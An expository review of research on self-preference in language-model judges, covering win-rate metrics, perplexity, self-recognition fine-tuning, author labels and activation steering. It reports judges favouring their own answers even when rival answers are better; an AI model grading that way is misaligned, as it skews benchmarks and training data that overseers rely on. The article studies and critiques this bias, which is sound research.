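# Paraphrase tests of self-preference in language-model judges: style, self-recognition and answer quality

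## Why a judge's preference for its own answers is hard to interpret

Developers often use one language model to grade the answers of others, since human graders are slow and expensive. The grading model is called a judge. Its verdicts are used in benchmark rankings and in training new models, so any systematic preference in them spreads to both. Many judges favor their own answers, which researchers call self-preference. Self-preference is hard to interpret because it could come from a fault in the judge or from its answers being better.

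Concern about self-preference dates from 2023. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They thought the data were too limited to draw a conclusion, and that a controlled study is difficult because rephrasing an answer in another model's style tends to change its quality. In *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023) found a similar bias in automatic metrics that score a summary by adding up the log-probabilities an underlying model assigns to the summary's tokens.

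### How a model serves as judge

Most of the experiments use pairwise comparison: the judge sees one question and two answers and picks the better. A typical prompt, the one that Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) use in *Beyond the Surface*, contains the question, the two texts under the names Response A and Response B, and an instruction to output a single letter. The letter alone is a coarse reading. Before producing it, the model assigns a probability to each letter, and researchers with access to those probabilities compute

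score of A = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

The division discards whatever probability the model put on other tokens. If p(A) is 0.60 and p(B) is 0.20, Response A scores 0.75.

Judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, usually the first. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two similar answers to each question and showed judges every pair in both orders. GPT-4 returned the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases, and Claude-v1 did so in 23.8%. The usual remedy is a position swap, in which the researcher asks for a verdict in each order and averages the two scores. Suppose a judge's own answer scores 0.80 when shown first and 0.40 when shown second. The average of 0.60 looks like a mild preference, although the two verdicts contradict each other.

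Papers differ in how they handle verdicts that change when the order of the answers is swapped. Zheng and colleagues count a win only when an answer wins in both orders, and otherwise call a tie. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, discard contradictory verdicts. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, call a tie when the two orders produce different winners, but if one order produces a tie and the other a winner, they count the win. Rates from different papers are therefore based on different sets of cases, and small differences between them mean little.

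The judge's "own" answer is a text that the same model wrote earlier, from a different prompt, and the judge normally sees it without an author's name. The rival answer is the other model's text. Self-preference means choosing one's own answer over the rival answer, or scoring it higher, for any reason. It becomes harmful self-preference when the rival answer is better by an independent standard, such as an answer key. Self-recognition is a model's measured ability to tell its own text from others' text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) use this term in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* without claiming that the model has a notion of itself.

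Even with an answer key, a judge's measured self-preference depends heavily on which cases are counted. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested judges on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and looked at pairs with exactly one correct answer. When the open model Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was correct 96.57% of the time. When only the rival answer was correct, the model still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can hold because cases where only the rival was correct were rare for so strong a model. The first figure may be good enough for someone using the judge to rank models, but the second is more relevant to whether it will catch its own mistakes.

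### Four candidate causes

An invented example shows how the possible causes can overlap. A judge compares two answers to the question of which day of the year 1 March is in a leap year. Its own earlier answer was: "To find the day number, let us add up the months. January has 31 days and February has 28, so 1 March is day 60." Another model correctly answered: "Day 61. That's 31 + 29, plus one." The judge picks its own answer.

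A judge may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. In this example, the judge's answer is wrong because it gives February 28 days in a leap year, although some graders might give it a little credit for showing its steps. If the question had asked about an ordinary year and both answers had stayed the same, day 60 would be correct and the same choice would be good judging. On open-ended questions, which have no answer key, an observer cannot easily tell whether the judge's own answer is better.

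Familiar wording could produce the same choice. If this judge habitually opens with "To find the day number, let us add up the months", it will find that phrase highly predictable, and it may reward predictable text. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) propose this hypothesis in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. The judge would not need to know who wrote each answer, so a third model with the same verbal habits would benefit just as much.

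A stronger claim is that the judge recognises that it wrote the first text and favours it for that reason. It might well recognise the text by its habitual opening, so the two explanations are hard to distinguish from the judge's behaviour alone. They may still be different processes within the model. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models react to their own text both in the entropy of their output (how widely they spread probability over the next token) and in explicit statements about authorship, and that these two reactions arise through distinct internal mechanisms.

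Another cause is shared belief, which Mahbub and Feng pointed out. The judge overlooked the leap year when it answered the question, and it overlooks it again when it grades. It would mark "61" as wrong however the answer was worded, and it would prefer a terse "Day 60" from another source to the correct answer. Mahbub and Feng argue that nobody could remove this cause completely without separating the judge's decisions from its beliefs about what is correct. A judge without an answer key has little else to rely on. It is doubtful whether shared belief should be called a bias, since the judge may only be repeating its original mistake.

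In the leap-year pair, familiar wording, recognised authorship and shared belief are all reasons for the judge to prefer its own answer. Any of them could explain that choice, so even a thousand similar choices would not show which was responsible.

### The quality gap and the bias term

Chen, Wang and colleagues put the problem of quality into a formula. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired contests in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between two strengths. Their judge scores each answer by its true quality, plus a bias that applies only to the judge's own answer. The chance that the judge chooses its own answer is then

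P(own) = σ(δ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here δ is the quality of the judge's own answer minus the quality of the rival answer, and b is the bias. The function σ turns a sum of zero into 50% and larger sums into percentages closer to 100%.

A judge whose answers are clearly better (δ = 1) and which has no bias (b = 0) chooses its own answers 73% of the time. So does a judge with δ = 0.5 and b = 0.5, even though half of its advantage is bias, because the win rate depends only on the sum of δ and b. Asking more questions of the same sort would therefore not separate the two judges. Telling them apart requires an estimate of δ that doesn't come from the judge's own choices.

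Telling a biased judge from an unbiased one takes a gold judgment, which is an outside verdict on quality from humans, an answer key or a panel of other models. Chen, Wang and colleagues define their DBG score (short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold judgment gives them. For the unbiased judge above, the gold win rate is also 73%, so the score is zero. For the biased one, the gold win rate is σ(0.5), or 62%, so the score is 11 points.

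The gold judgment is the majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and one result shows why it is needed. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct both judged the same pairs of their answers to AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. Qwen gave itself a win rate of 52.3%, and Llama gave Qwen 50.0%. The gold judgment gave Qwen 54.5%, so Qwen's DBG score is −2.2 points. The disagreement between the two judges comes from Llama, which gave itself 50.0% where the gold judgment gave it 45.5%. Without the gold judgment, Qwen would seem to favour itself slightly. The experiment used 500 instructions, so a win rate near one half has a standard error of about 2 points, and Qwen's negative score is only weak evidence that it underrates itself.

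The panel is also imperfect. On 100 instructions, human annotators preferred the larger of two Llama models 63% of the time and the panel preferred it 66% of the time, but the panel and the annotators agreed on only 74% of the individual instructions. A DBG score of two or three points could easily result from the panel's errors.

The same logic applies to ranks instead of win rates. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the rank outside judges give the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Counting only first places would have missed this for models whose answers seldom came first.

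A DBG score also depends on how close the two answers are in quality. A bias of b = 0.5 adds 12 percentage points to the win rate when the answers are equally good (δ = 0), but less than 2 points when δ is 3, because the judge would choose its own answer nearly every time even without the bias. A strong model facing weak rivals can therefore score near zero, while an evenly matched model with the same b scores high.

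The published win rates are also hard to interpret because they are counts of wins, not averages of σ(δ + b). For each question, Chen, Wang and colleagues count a win if the judge's averaged probability for its own answer is the higher of the two. If δ = 1 on every question, an unbiased judge would win 100% of the time by this count, while the average of σ(δ + b) would be 73%. They defend the count as a reasonable approximation when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. But when answers are close in quality, a small bias will look large if it moves the probability past 0.5 on many questions, and a bias that never does so won't affect the win rate.

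The most serious complication is that the formula has no term for a judge that cannot tell good answers from bad. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the difference between a judge's rate and the true rate into two parts:

difference = (share of questions where the judge's answer is worse × how often it picks that answer anyway) − (share where its answer is better × how often it rejects that answer)

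They call the first part "unearned credit" and the second "unrecognized merit". A judge that decides by tossing a coin, and whose own answers are better than the rival's on only 10% of questions, would have unearned credit of 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 points, and unrecognized merit of 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 points. The difference is 40 points, even though the judge has no preference for its own answers. This probably happens with real judges too. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, has a DBG score of 41.7 points in *Beyond the Surface*. When Roytburg and colleagues reanalyzed the AlpacaEval data released with that paper, they found that this model gave its own inferior answers an average score of 49.8%, almost exactly what a coin toss would give.

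The two parts can also cancel. Suppose a judge's answers are better on 60% of questions and worse on the other 40%. If it picks its worse answers 30% of the time and rejects its better ones 20% of the time, each part comes to 12 percentage points and the difference is zero. The total would then not show the harmful self-preference, even though it occurs on 30% of the questions where the judge's answer is worse.

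Even with a perfect gold judgment and a competent judge, subtracting quality would remove only one possible cause of the preference. The resulting b would still combine the effects of familiar wording, recognised authorship and shared belief. Some researchers therefore also alter the texts or the judge. Chen, Wang and colleagues, for example, rewrite both answers into a common style. Other researchers measure familiarity directly.

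### Perplexity as a measure of familiarity

The usual measure is perplexity. For an answer of m tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/m) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₘ) )

where p₁ is the probability the model assigns to the first token, p₂ the probability it assigns to the second token once it has read the first, and so on. The lowest possible value is 1, for a text that the model predicts with certainty. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens each time.

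If the judge reads the leap-year question and then assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "Day", 0.8 to "60" and 0.9 to the full stop, the product for this three-token answer is 0.36. The perplexity is the cube root of 1/0.36, about 1.41. This judge is mistaken about the date and would assign "61" a probability of only 0.05. Replacing "60" with "61", with the other probabilities unchanged, lowers the product to 0.0225 and raises the perplexity to about 3.54.

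The two answers have the same style, but the perplexity more than doubled because the judge assigned that conclusion a low probability. Perplexity conditioned on the question, which Wataoka and colleagues use, therefore depends on both an answer's style and its claims. The effect of a single unexpected token shrinks as answers get longer. In a 100-token answer, the same token would raise perplexity by only about 3%, although a different conclusion usually comes with different reasoning, and so with more than one unexpected token.

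If judges favour low-perplexity answers, the cause could be familiar wording, shared belief or both. Paraphrasing does not fully separate these explanations. If the judge rewrites a rival's answer of "Day 61" in its own habitual phrases, most of the tokens become more predictable, but the number 61 remains as improbable to that judge as before.

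## Experiments that change the judge or the author label

If judges favour their own answers because they recognise them, a judge that gets better at recognising its own text should also favour it more. Panickssery and colleagues tested this by training judges to pick out their own summaries of news articles. Other researchers have compared several judges on the same material, told judges who wrote an answer, or altered a judge's internal activity while it read. None of these methods depends on rewording an answer, which may also change its quality.

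### Training judges to recognise their own text

Panickssery and colleagues sampled 1,000 articles each from XSUM, which pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and CNN/DailyMail, whose summaries are three or four short highlights. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (the 7-billion-parameter chat version) each summarised the articles, which also came with human summaries. The researchers then gave a judge model an article, its own summary and one other, and asked either which summary it had written or which it preferred. The probability it assigned to its own summary, averaged over both orders of the summaries, was its recognition score for the first question and its preference score for the second. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

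Without additional training, GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of the other two models and humans with 73.5% accuracy. Its recognition score was 0.67 on XSUM and 0.75 on CNN/DailyMail, and its preference scores on the same datasets were 0.71 and 0.91. The other two models performed close to chance. The paper reports better than 50% accuracy for all three, but GPT-3.5's recognition score on CNN/DailyMail was 0.48. GPT-4's ability also depended on having two texts to compare. When it saw one summary at a time, the average probability it gave to being the author was below 0.2, whoever had written the summary.

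GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was probably partly justified. Human annotators chose them over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63%. GPT-4 favored them by more than the annotators did, particularly on CNN/DailyMail.

The main experiment fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which means training them further on examples of a task. The task was to name their own summary in a pair, with 500 articles for training and the other 500 for testing. Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned control models to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, to answer "1" every time, or to answer at random. These are the scores for GPT-3.5 when the training and test articles came from the same collection:

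| GPT-3.5 trained to | XSUM recognition | XSUM preference | CNN/DailyMail recognition | CNN/DailyMail preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no extra training) | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| pick its own summary | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| pick the longer summary | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| pick the one with more vowels | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| pick the more readable one | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
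| always answer "1" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| answer at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The self-recognition and self-preference scores have an almost perfectly linear relation, which is the paper's best-known result. The effect also carried over from one dataset to another. After training on XSUM, GPT-3.5 scored 0.74 for recognition and 0.75 for preference on CNN/DailyMail.

The evidence from Llama 2 is weaker. The paper reports that both models exceeded 90% accuracy after 500 examples, but its detailed results support this only for GPT-3.5. Llama 2's recognition score stayed below 0.80 in every test. Its accuracy was still below 90% when verdicts that changed with the order of the summaries were excluded. It was then right 89% of the time on XSUM, but on CNN/DailyMail 93% of its verdicts changed with the order, and about half of the rest were wrong.

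### Other explanations for the correlation

Panickssery and colleagues included the control models to check that fine-tuning had not introduced some other cause, and were reassured that these models fell on the same line. I think the controls suggest the opposite, or at least weaken the case. Training GPT-3.5 to pick longer summaries taught it nothing about authorship, yet on CNN/DailyMail it lowered both recognition, to 0.17, and preference, to 0.19. The likely reason is that GPT-3.5's own summaries there were usually shorter, and it kept picking the longer summary whichever question it was asked.

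This is plausible because the recognition and preference prompts use the same system message and layout, and both end by asking for only "1" or "2". A model that has learned one rule for choosing between two summaries may apply it to any prompt with that format. For example, GPT-3.5 learned in recognition training to output the number of its own summary, and it may have kept doing so when asked which summary it preferred.

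Recognition training also increased self-preference when GPT-3.5 rated XSUM summaries one at a time, from 1 to 5, instead of in pairs. Its score for its own summaries relative to human ones rose from 0.53 to 0.75, where 0.5 means equal ratings. The evidence is only partial, because training on readability also raised that score, to 0.62, and recognition training raised the score relative to GPT-4's summaries only from 0.50 to 0.53.

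Greater confidence could also produce part of the correlation. Fine-tuning on recognition made the models' probabilities more extreme. A judge that gives its own summary a probability of 0.6 on both the recognition and preference questions might give it 0.9 on both after training, while still favouring the same summary. This may have happened on XSUM. The share of GPT-3.5's preference verdicts that changed with the order of the summaries fell from 58% to 9%. Among the consistent verdicts, the share favouring its own summary rose less, from 72% to 94%.

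Greater confidence cannot explain the result on CNN/DailyMail, however. Before recognition training, GPT-3.5 leaned slightly against its own summaries on both questions in this dataset, so greater confidence alone should have lowered both scores. Instead, both rose above 0.95, and the share of all pairs in which the model preferred its own summary in both orders rose from 15% to 96%. Recognition training clearly changed which summaries the model chose, but a single learned rule for both questions would explain that change just as well as recognition would.

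Causation might also run the other way, from quality to recognition. To address this, Panickssery and colleagues asked judges to compare summaries by the fine-tuned models with summaries by the original ones. They excluded some runs in which the writing had broken down, sometimes into only the characters "1" and "2". In the rest, the average preference for the fine-tuned model's summaries was 0.46, slightly below an even 0.5, so the fine-tuned models probably hadn't simply become better writers. But a judge asked which text it wrote might still name the one it considers better.

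*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) found signs that models asked to identify their own answer pick the one they think is best. Ten models wrote "security questions" whose answers were meant to reveal the author, and each model then tried to find its own answer among two, three or five. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. Weaker models tended to identify stronger models' answers as their own. The overall pattern stayed the same when the models were asked which answer they preferred. Some models exceeded 90% accuracy on particular questions, often because a standard preamble, a refusal or unusual formatting revealed the author.

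If judges choose the better text both when asked which text they wrote and when asked which they prefer, recognition and preference will be correlated even when recognition plays no part. Models may still be able to recognise their own text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed, with some models performing clearly above chance, and Mahbub and Feng found that stronger models recognise their own answers better. But a high score on a recognition question doesn't establish what the model used to answer it.

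Panickssery and colleagues wrote that the correlation alone does not prove causation, that proof would need tools for examining a model's internal mechanisms which did not yet exist, and that they had not controlled for the quality of the summaries. They also distinguished the claim that models better at recognition show more self-preference from the claim that a judge prefers a particular text because it recognises that text as its own. Their fine-tuning results bear on the first claim. To test the second, they suggested paraphrasing the text to inhibit recognition.

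### Comparing the same texts across judges

All three of their untrained judges showed the most self-preference when the competing summary was written by a human. That could reflect a preference for model-written text in general, which can be tested by giving the same texts to other judges. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) did this with data that Laurito and colleagues published in 2025. In that data, five models each described 109 products, 100 academic papers and 250 films, and the same five models then chose between each of these descriptions and one written by a human.

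Żatuchin models the share of cases in which judge j chose the text of writer i over the human text as

share = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ (only when i and j are the same model)

Here μ is a baseline, aᵢ is the general appeal of the writer's texts, bⱼ is the judge's general liking for model-written text, and γ is any extra preference for the judge's own text. When every judge is paired with every writer, γ equals the average share when judges assess their own texts minus the average share when they assess other models' texts.

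On the product descriptions these averages were 78.8% and 77.5%. Over all three sets γ was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The largest estimate, 5.4 points on films, was also the noisiest. GPT-4's choices alone would have looked like strong self-preference on the product descriptions, but all five judges chose GPT-4's descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time.

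The design would probably have missed an effect of less than about 3 points. The judges also never had to choose between their own text and another model's, as they usually do in a benchmark, and the models are several generations old. Żatuchin applied the same calculation to an earlier experiment in which four models answered questions using two background passages, one retrieved and one written by a model. The own-model effect there was 14.8 points. But a passage that a model writes about a factual question repeats the answer that model would already give, so the larger effect may well come from that agreement.

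Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, went further and removed the judges' own prose. They gave ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, a pool of 200 one-sentence story ingredients (events, characters, settings and points of style). Each model chose, 30 times, the 20 ingredients it considered most useful for one story. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, how much the ingredients depended on each other, and whether they made a story worth telling. The ingredients had fixed wording and appeared in random order, so no selection carried its author's style.

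Each model's selections still had a recognisable pattern. A simple classifier that assigned each selection to the model whose other selections it most resembled was right 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Two judges, Grok 4.3 and the smaller Qwen model, scored their own selections significantly lower than those of other models. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model much like Żatuchin's, with separate terms for each judge's severity and for the quality of each model's selections.

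Whether self-preference disappears under these controls depends on whether two of the judges are included. With all ten judges, the estimate was an extra 0.18 points for a judge's own selections, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.23. Without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores, it fell to 0.003. Neither of the two scored its own selections noticeably higher than the others, but a judge that gives everything about the same score will appear to favour its own work if other judges mark that work down. The coin-tossing judge in the previous section has the same problem.

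Chae and colleagues also kept all ten judges and allowed the effect to differ between them. The estimate was again 0.18, but the interval ran from −0.08 to 0.44. The experiment therefore found no reliable self-preference shared across judges, though individual judges may still have one. The effect varied considerably between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41 points.

The result is also a limited test of the possible causes. Chae and colleagues argue that familiarity cannot matter much here, because each judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. But they didn't measure perplexity, and every selection used the same pre-written sentences. They also didn't ask the judges to identify their own selections. A classifier trained on the other 299 selections could spot a pattern that a judge reading a single list would miss. If the judges did miss it, the result is what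 the recognition hypothesis predicts, as Chae and colleagues suggest.

### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

If each summary is labelled with its source, a judge does not need to recognise its own writing. Panickssery and colleagues added such labels for their untrained judges, either correctly or with the two names exchanged. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with exchanged ones, so after the exchange it mostly preferred the other summary, which carried its name. GPT-3.5's preference fell from 0.61 to 0.46. On CNN/DailyMail the exchange made little difference, with GPT-4's preference falling from 0.94 to 0.89. Llama 2's preference did not change on either collection.

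GPT-4 might favour a summary labelled "GPT-4" because it identifies the name as its own, or because it associates the name with good work. The second explanation is plausible. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged texts under true and false names. The label "Claude" raised scores regardless of who had written the text, and "Gemini" lowered them. Even Gemini marked its own work down severely when the labels were correct.

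The second experiment by Chae and colleagues used author labels that did not name any model. They paired one of the judge's own selections with one by another model that the judge had scored nearly the same when neither was labelled. The judge then scored each selection separately, sometimes labelled as "your own selection" and sometimes as coming from "another language model". Both labels appeared on both kinds of selection, so half of them were false. Each of the ten judges had 40 pairs.

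The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when it was labelled as the judge's own than when it was labelled as another model's. Its true source had almost no effect. With the "own" label, the judge's selections averaged 4.92 and the others 4.91. Chae and colleagues had picked the pairs for their equal scores, and these averages show that the matching worked, so differences in quality cannot explain the effect of the label. Because of that matching, the near-equality isn't independent evidence against self-preference.

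All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own than to selections labeled as another model's. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges gave higher scores under the "own" label and lower scores under the other label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores under the other label. Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels, but less under the "own" label.

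Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment on research proposals, after a model outside the panel had rewritten them in a common style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Simple favouritism would have raised all three scores, so perhaps the label also changes what a judge expects from a text, and the judge therefore rates a proposal labelled as its own as more original and less practical.

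These results show that information about authorship can change a judge's verdict on identical material. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports similar evidence from tests that use words instead of answers. In those tests, models favour the name of the model they identify as, and they favour "me" over "not me" even when the test mentions no names.

According to the recognition hypothesis, a judge works out from an unlabelled text that it is the author, and this conclusion then raises the score it gives. An author label tells the judge that it wrote the text, so an experiment with labels can test only whether believing this raises the score. Similarly, a teacher might mark an essay up on seeing a friend's name on it, yet be unable to pick out that friend's work from a pile of anonymous essays. A system that tells a judge which answers are its own creates a bias that developers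 could avoid by leaving that information out.

### Steering the judge's activations

Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to change which text it treats as its own without putting an author label in the prompt. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates. In a method called steering, researchers add a fixed list of numbers, a vector, to these activations and observe how the output changes.

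Ackerman and Panickssery (2024; Nina Panickssery, not the Arjun Panickssery of the fine-tuning study), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, looked for a vector connected with authorship. They took 290 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a human, whose authors the model had identified correctly. They then subtracted the average activations for the human texts from those for the model's own. Adding the resulting vector in the middle layers made the model always claim authorship, whoever had written the text, and subtracting it made the model always deny authorship. Removing that direction from the activations cut the share of texts the model claimed as its own from about 50% to under 30%.

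In a further test, they added the vector only to the tokens of the text being examined, not to the model's answer. This could also change which of two texts the model claimed to have written. It is the closest equivalent to an author label that works by changing how the model reads the text.

It is less clear that the vector represents this particular model's authorship. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, and those at the opposite end were unpleasant or highly technical, which suggests that it represents the typical manner of a chat assistant. The recognition tests raise the same doubt. Llama 3 could at first tell its summaries from those of other models, partly by their length. After Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all texts to the same length, it could still tell its own text from human text but mostly not from that of other chat models. They do have some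 evidence that Llama 3 learned to recognize its own style, because the base version, which had no chat training, performed at chance when it saw one text at a time.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) later steered a larger Llama model along a different direction, one related to how uncertain the model is about the next token. Steering the tokens before the summary steadily changed how often the model claimed to have written it, but steering only the summary's own tokens did not. The experiment used only 20 texts by the model and 20 by humans, but it suggests that steering can change how likely a model is to answer "me" without changing how it processes the text.

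Neither of these experiments measured which text the model thought better. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, steered that verdict directly. Their judge was Llama 3.1 8B, which compared its own one-sentence XSUM summaries with GPT-3.5's. A majority vote of three other models served as the gold judgment. They built some vectors by averaging, from the difference between activations on biased and unbiased verdicts, and others by optimisation, which adjusts the vector until the judge switches to the rival summary on biased examples. They then counted how many verdicts changed:

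| Method | Harmful self-preference reversed | Correct self-preference reversed | Correct choice of rival reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Averaged vector, authors labelled | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimised vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Optimised vector, authors labelled | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning on gold verdicts | 49% | 11% | 8% |

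Steering corrected 97% of harmful verdicts, the paper's headline figure, but the averaged vectors also overturned around nine in ten of the judge's correct choices of its own summary. Always picking the other model's summary would have had much the same effect. The optimised vector overturned fewer of these correct choices when authors were hidden, but it also reversed half of the judge's correct choices of the other model's summary. Fine-tuning corrected only half as many harmful verdicts but left most of the sound ones unchanged, which would make it the better choice in practice. Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that steering is unstable, and suggest that self-preference may involve several directions in the activations or may not be linear.

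Even the 97% figure depends on the gold judgments being right. Barzdukas and colleagues compared 283 of the panel's gold judgments with human ones. People agreed with 80.2% of them overall, but with only 43.8% in the cases classed as harmful self-preference. In more than half of those cases, people did not agree that the judge had chosen the worse summary, so reversing the judge's verdict may not have been an improvement.

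*Breaking the Mirror* derived its vectors from the judge's verdicts on quality, so their success cannot show that recognition caused those verdicts. A more direct test would add Ackerman and Panickssery's authorship vector to the tokens of a rival answer, confirm that the judge now claims to have written it, and then ask the judge which answer is better. If the judge's preference changed with its claim of authorship, and a random vector of the same size had no such effect, that would be much stronger evidence that recognition is a cause of self-preference than a correlation across fine-tuned models.

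## Perplexity studies: do judges favour familiar text whoever wrote it?

If judges favour their own answers because the wording is familiar, they should favour another model's equally predictable answer just as much. Researchers can look for this pattern without altering any text by computing the judge's perplexity for many existing answers and comparing its verdicts with human ones. Wataoka and colleagues did this on a large public collection of conversations, after measuring how strongly each judge favoured its own answers.

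### A bias score based on human votes

The collection holds 33,000 dialogues from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Each dialogue includes the human verdict, which may be a tie. Eight of the models that wrote answers also served as judges: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Each judge explained its verdict before giving it, and Wataoka and colleagues averaged its scores over both orders of the answers.

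Their metric comes from research on fairness in classifiers. A hiring classifier satisfies "equal opportunity" if it accepts the same share of qualified candidates from each group, such as men and women. Here an answer counts as qualified if people preferred it, and the two groups are the judge's own answers and the rival answers:

bias = P(judge picks own | people preferred own) − P(judge picks rival | people preferred rival)

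The score is 0 if the judge agrees with people equally often in both cases, and 1 if it always picks its own answer. A judge that chooses at random scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. This is an advantage over the DBG score, which can be high for a judge that is incompetent but not biased.

GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight. These are the counts for pairs that included one of its answers:

| | GPT-4 picked its own answer | GPT-4 picked the rival answer |
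|---|---|---|
| People preferred GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 |
| People preferred the rival answer | 160 | 118 |

GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs where they preferred its answer (0.945), but in 118 of the 278 where they preferred the rival answer (0.425). The difference between these rates was 0.520 for GPT-4 and also well above zero for Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B. It was close to zero for the other five judges, and slightly negative for three of them.

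Win rates computed from the same counts suggest much less self-preference. GPT-4 picked its own answer in 89.9% of these pairs and people picked it in 87.6%, so with people as the gold judgment its DBG score would be only 2.3 points. GPT-4 disagreed with people in its own favour 160 times and in the rival's favour 108 times, and these disagreements largely cancel in the win rates. The equal-opportunity score prevents this by giving the 278 pairs that people awarded to the rival as much weight as the other 1,960.

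### How voting errors inflate the score

Mistaken votes distort the results most in that smaller group. In an invented example, a model's answers are truly better than the rival's in 950 of 1,000 pairs. The judge is always right, and people vote for the worse answer 10% of the time, at random. People then prefer the model's answer in 860 pairs (855 correct votes and 5 mistakes) and the rival's in 140 (45 correct votes and 95 mistakes).

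The judge agrees with the voters in 855 of the 860 pairs (0.994) and in 45 of the 140 (0.321). The difference between these rates gives it a bias score of about 0.67, higher than GPT-4's, even though it is a perfect judge with no preference for its own answers. In most of the cases that look like harmful self-preference, the voters were wrong.

Random errors could account for GPT-4's actual counts. If its answers were truly better in 94.4% of pairs, people misjudged 7.7% of pairs, and GPT-4 misjudged 5.1% without favouring either side, the expected counts would match all four cells of the table to within one pair. This isn't evidence that GPT-4 was unbiased, since three adjustable numbers can often reproduce four counts with a fixed total. Real errors are also unlikely to be random, because people and judges probably both make more of them when two answers are close in quality. Still, a score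 of 0.520 is compatible with no self-preference, and the human votes alone can't show whether GPT-4 had any.

Wataoka and colleagues acknowledge that equal opportunity is not an ideal standard when the reference verdicts are biased. The illustration holds even if the votes are unbiased, as long as some are mistaken. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), which applies the same metric to judges that compare résumés, assumes that nobody can observe a résumé's quality directly. It therefore estimates the bias both from human annotations and from a statistical model that holds content quality constant. The second estimate does not depend on individual votes, but its accuracy depends on how well the model accounts for quality.

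### Sorting answers by perplexity

To look for the cause of self-preference, Wataoka and colleagues computed the judge's perplexity for both answers in each pair, given the question, and sorted the pairs into bins by the difference. Within each bin, they compared how often the judge and people picked answer A. If predictability affected a judge's choices no more than it affected people's, the judge's rate would follow the human rate across the bins.

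The curves for Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Koala-13B and oasst-pythia-12B were steeper than the human curve, meaning that these judges favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. StableLM showed no clear tendency. The result for Dolly is uncertain because the paper's text includes it among the judges with the tendency, but a caption lists it as an exception.

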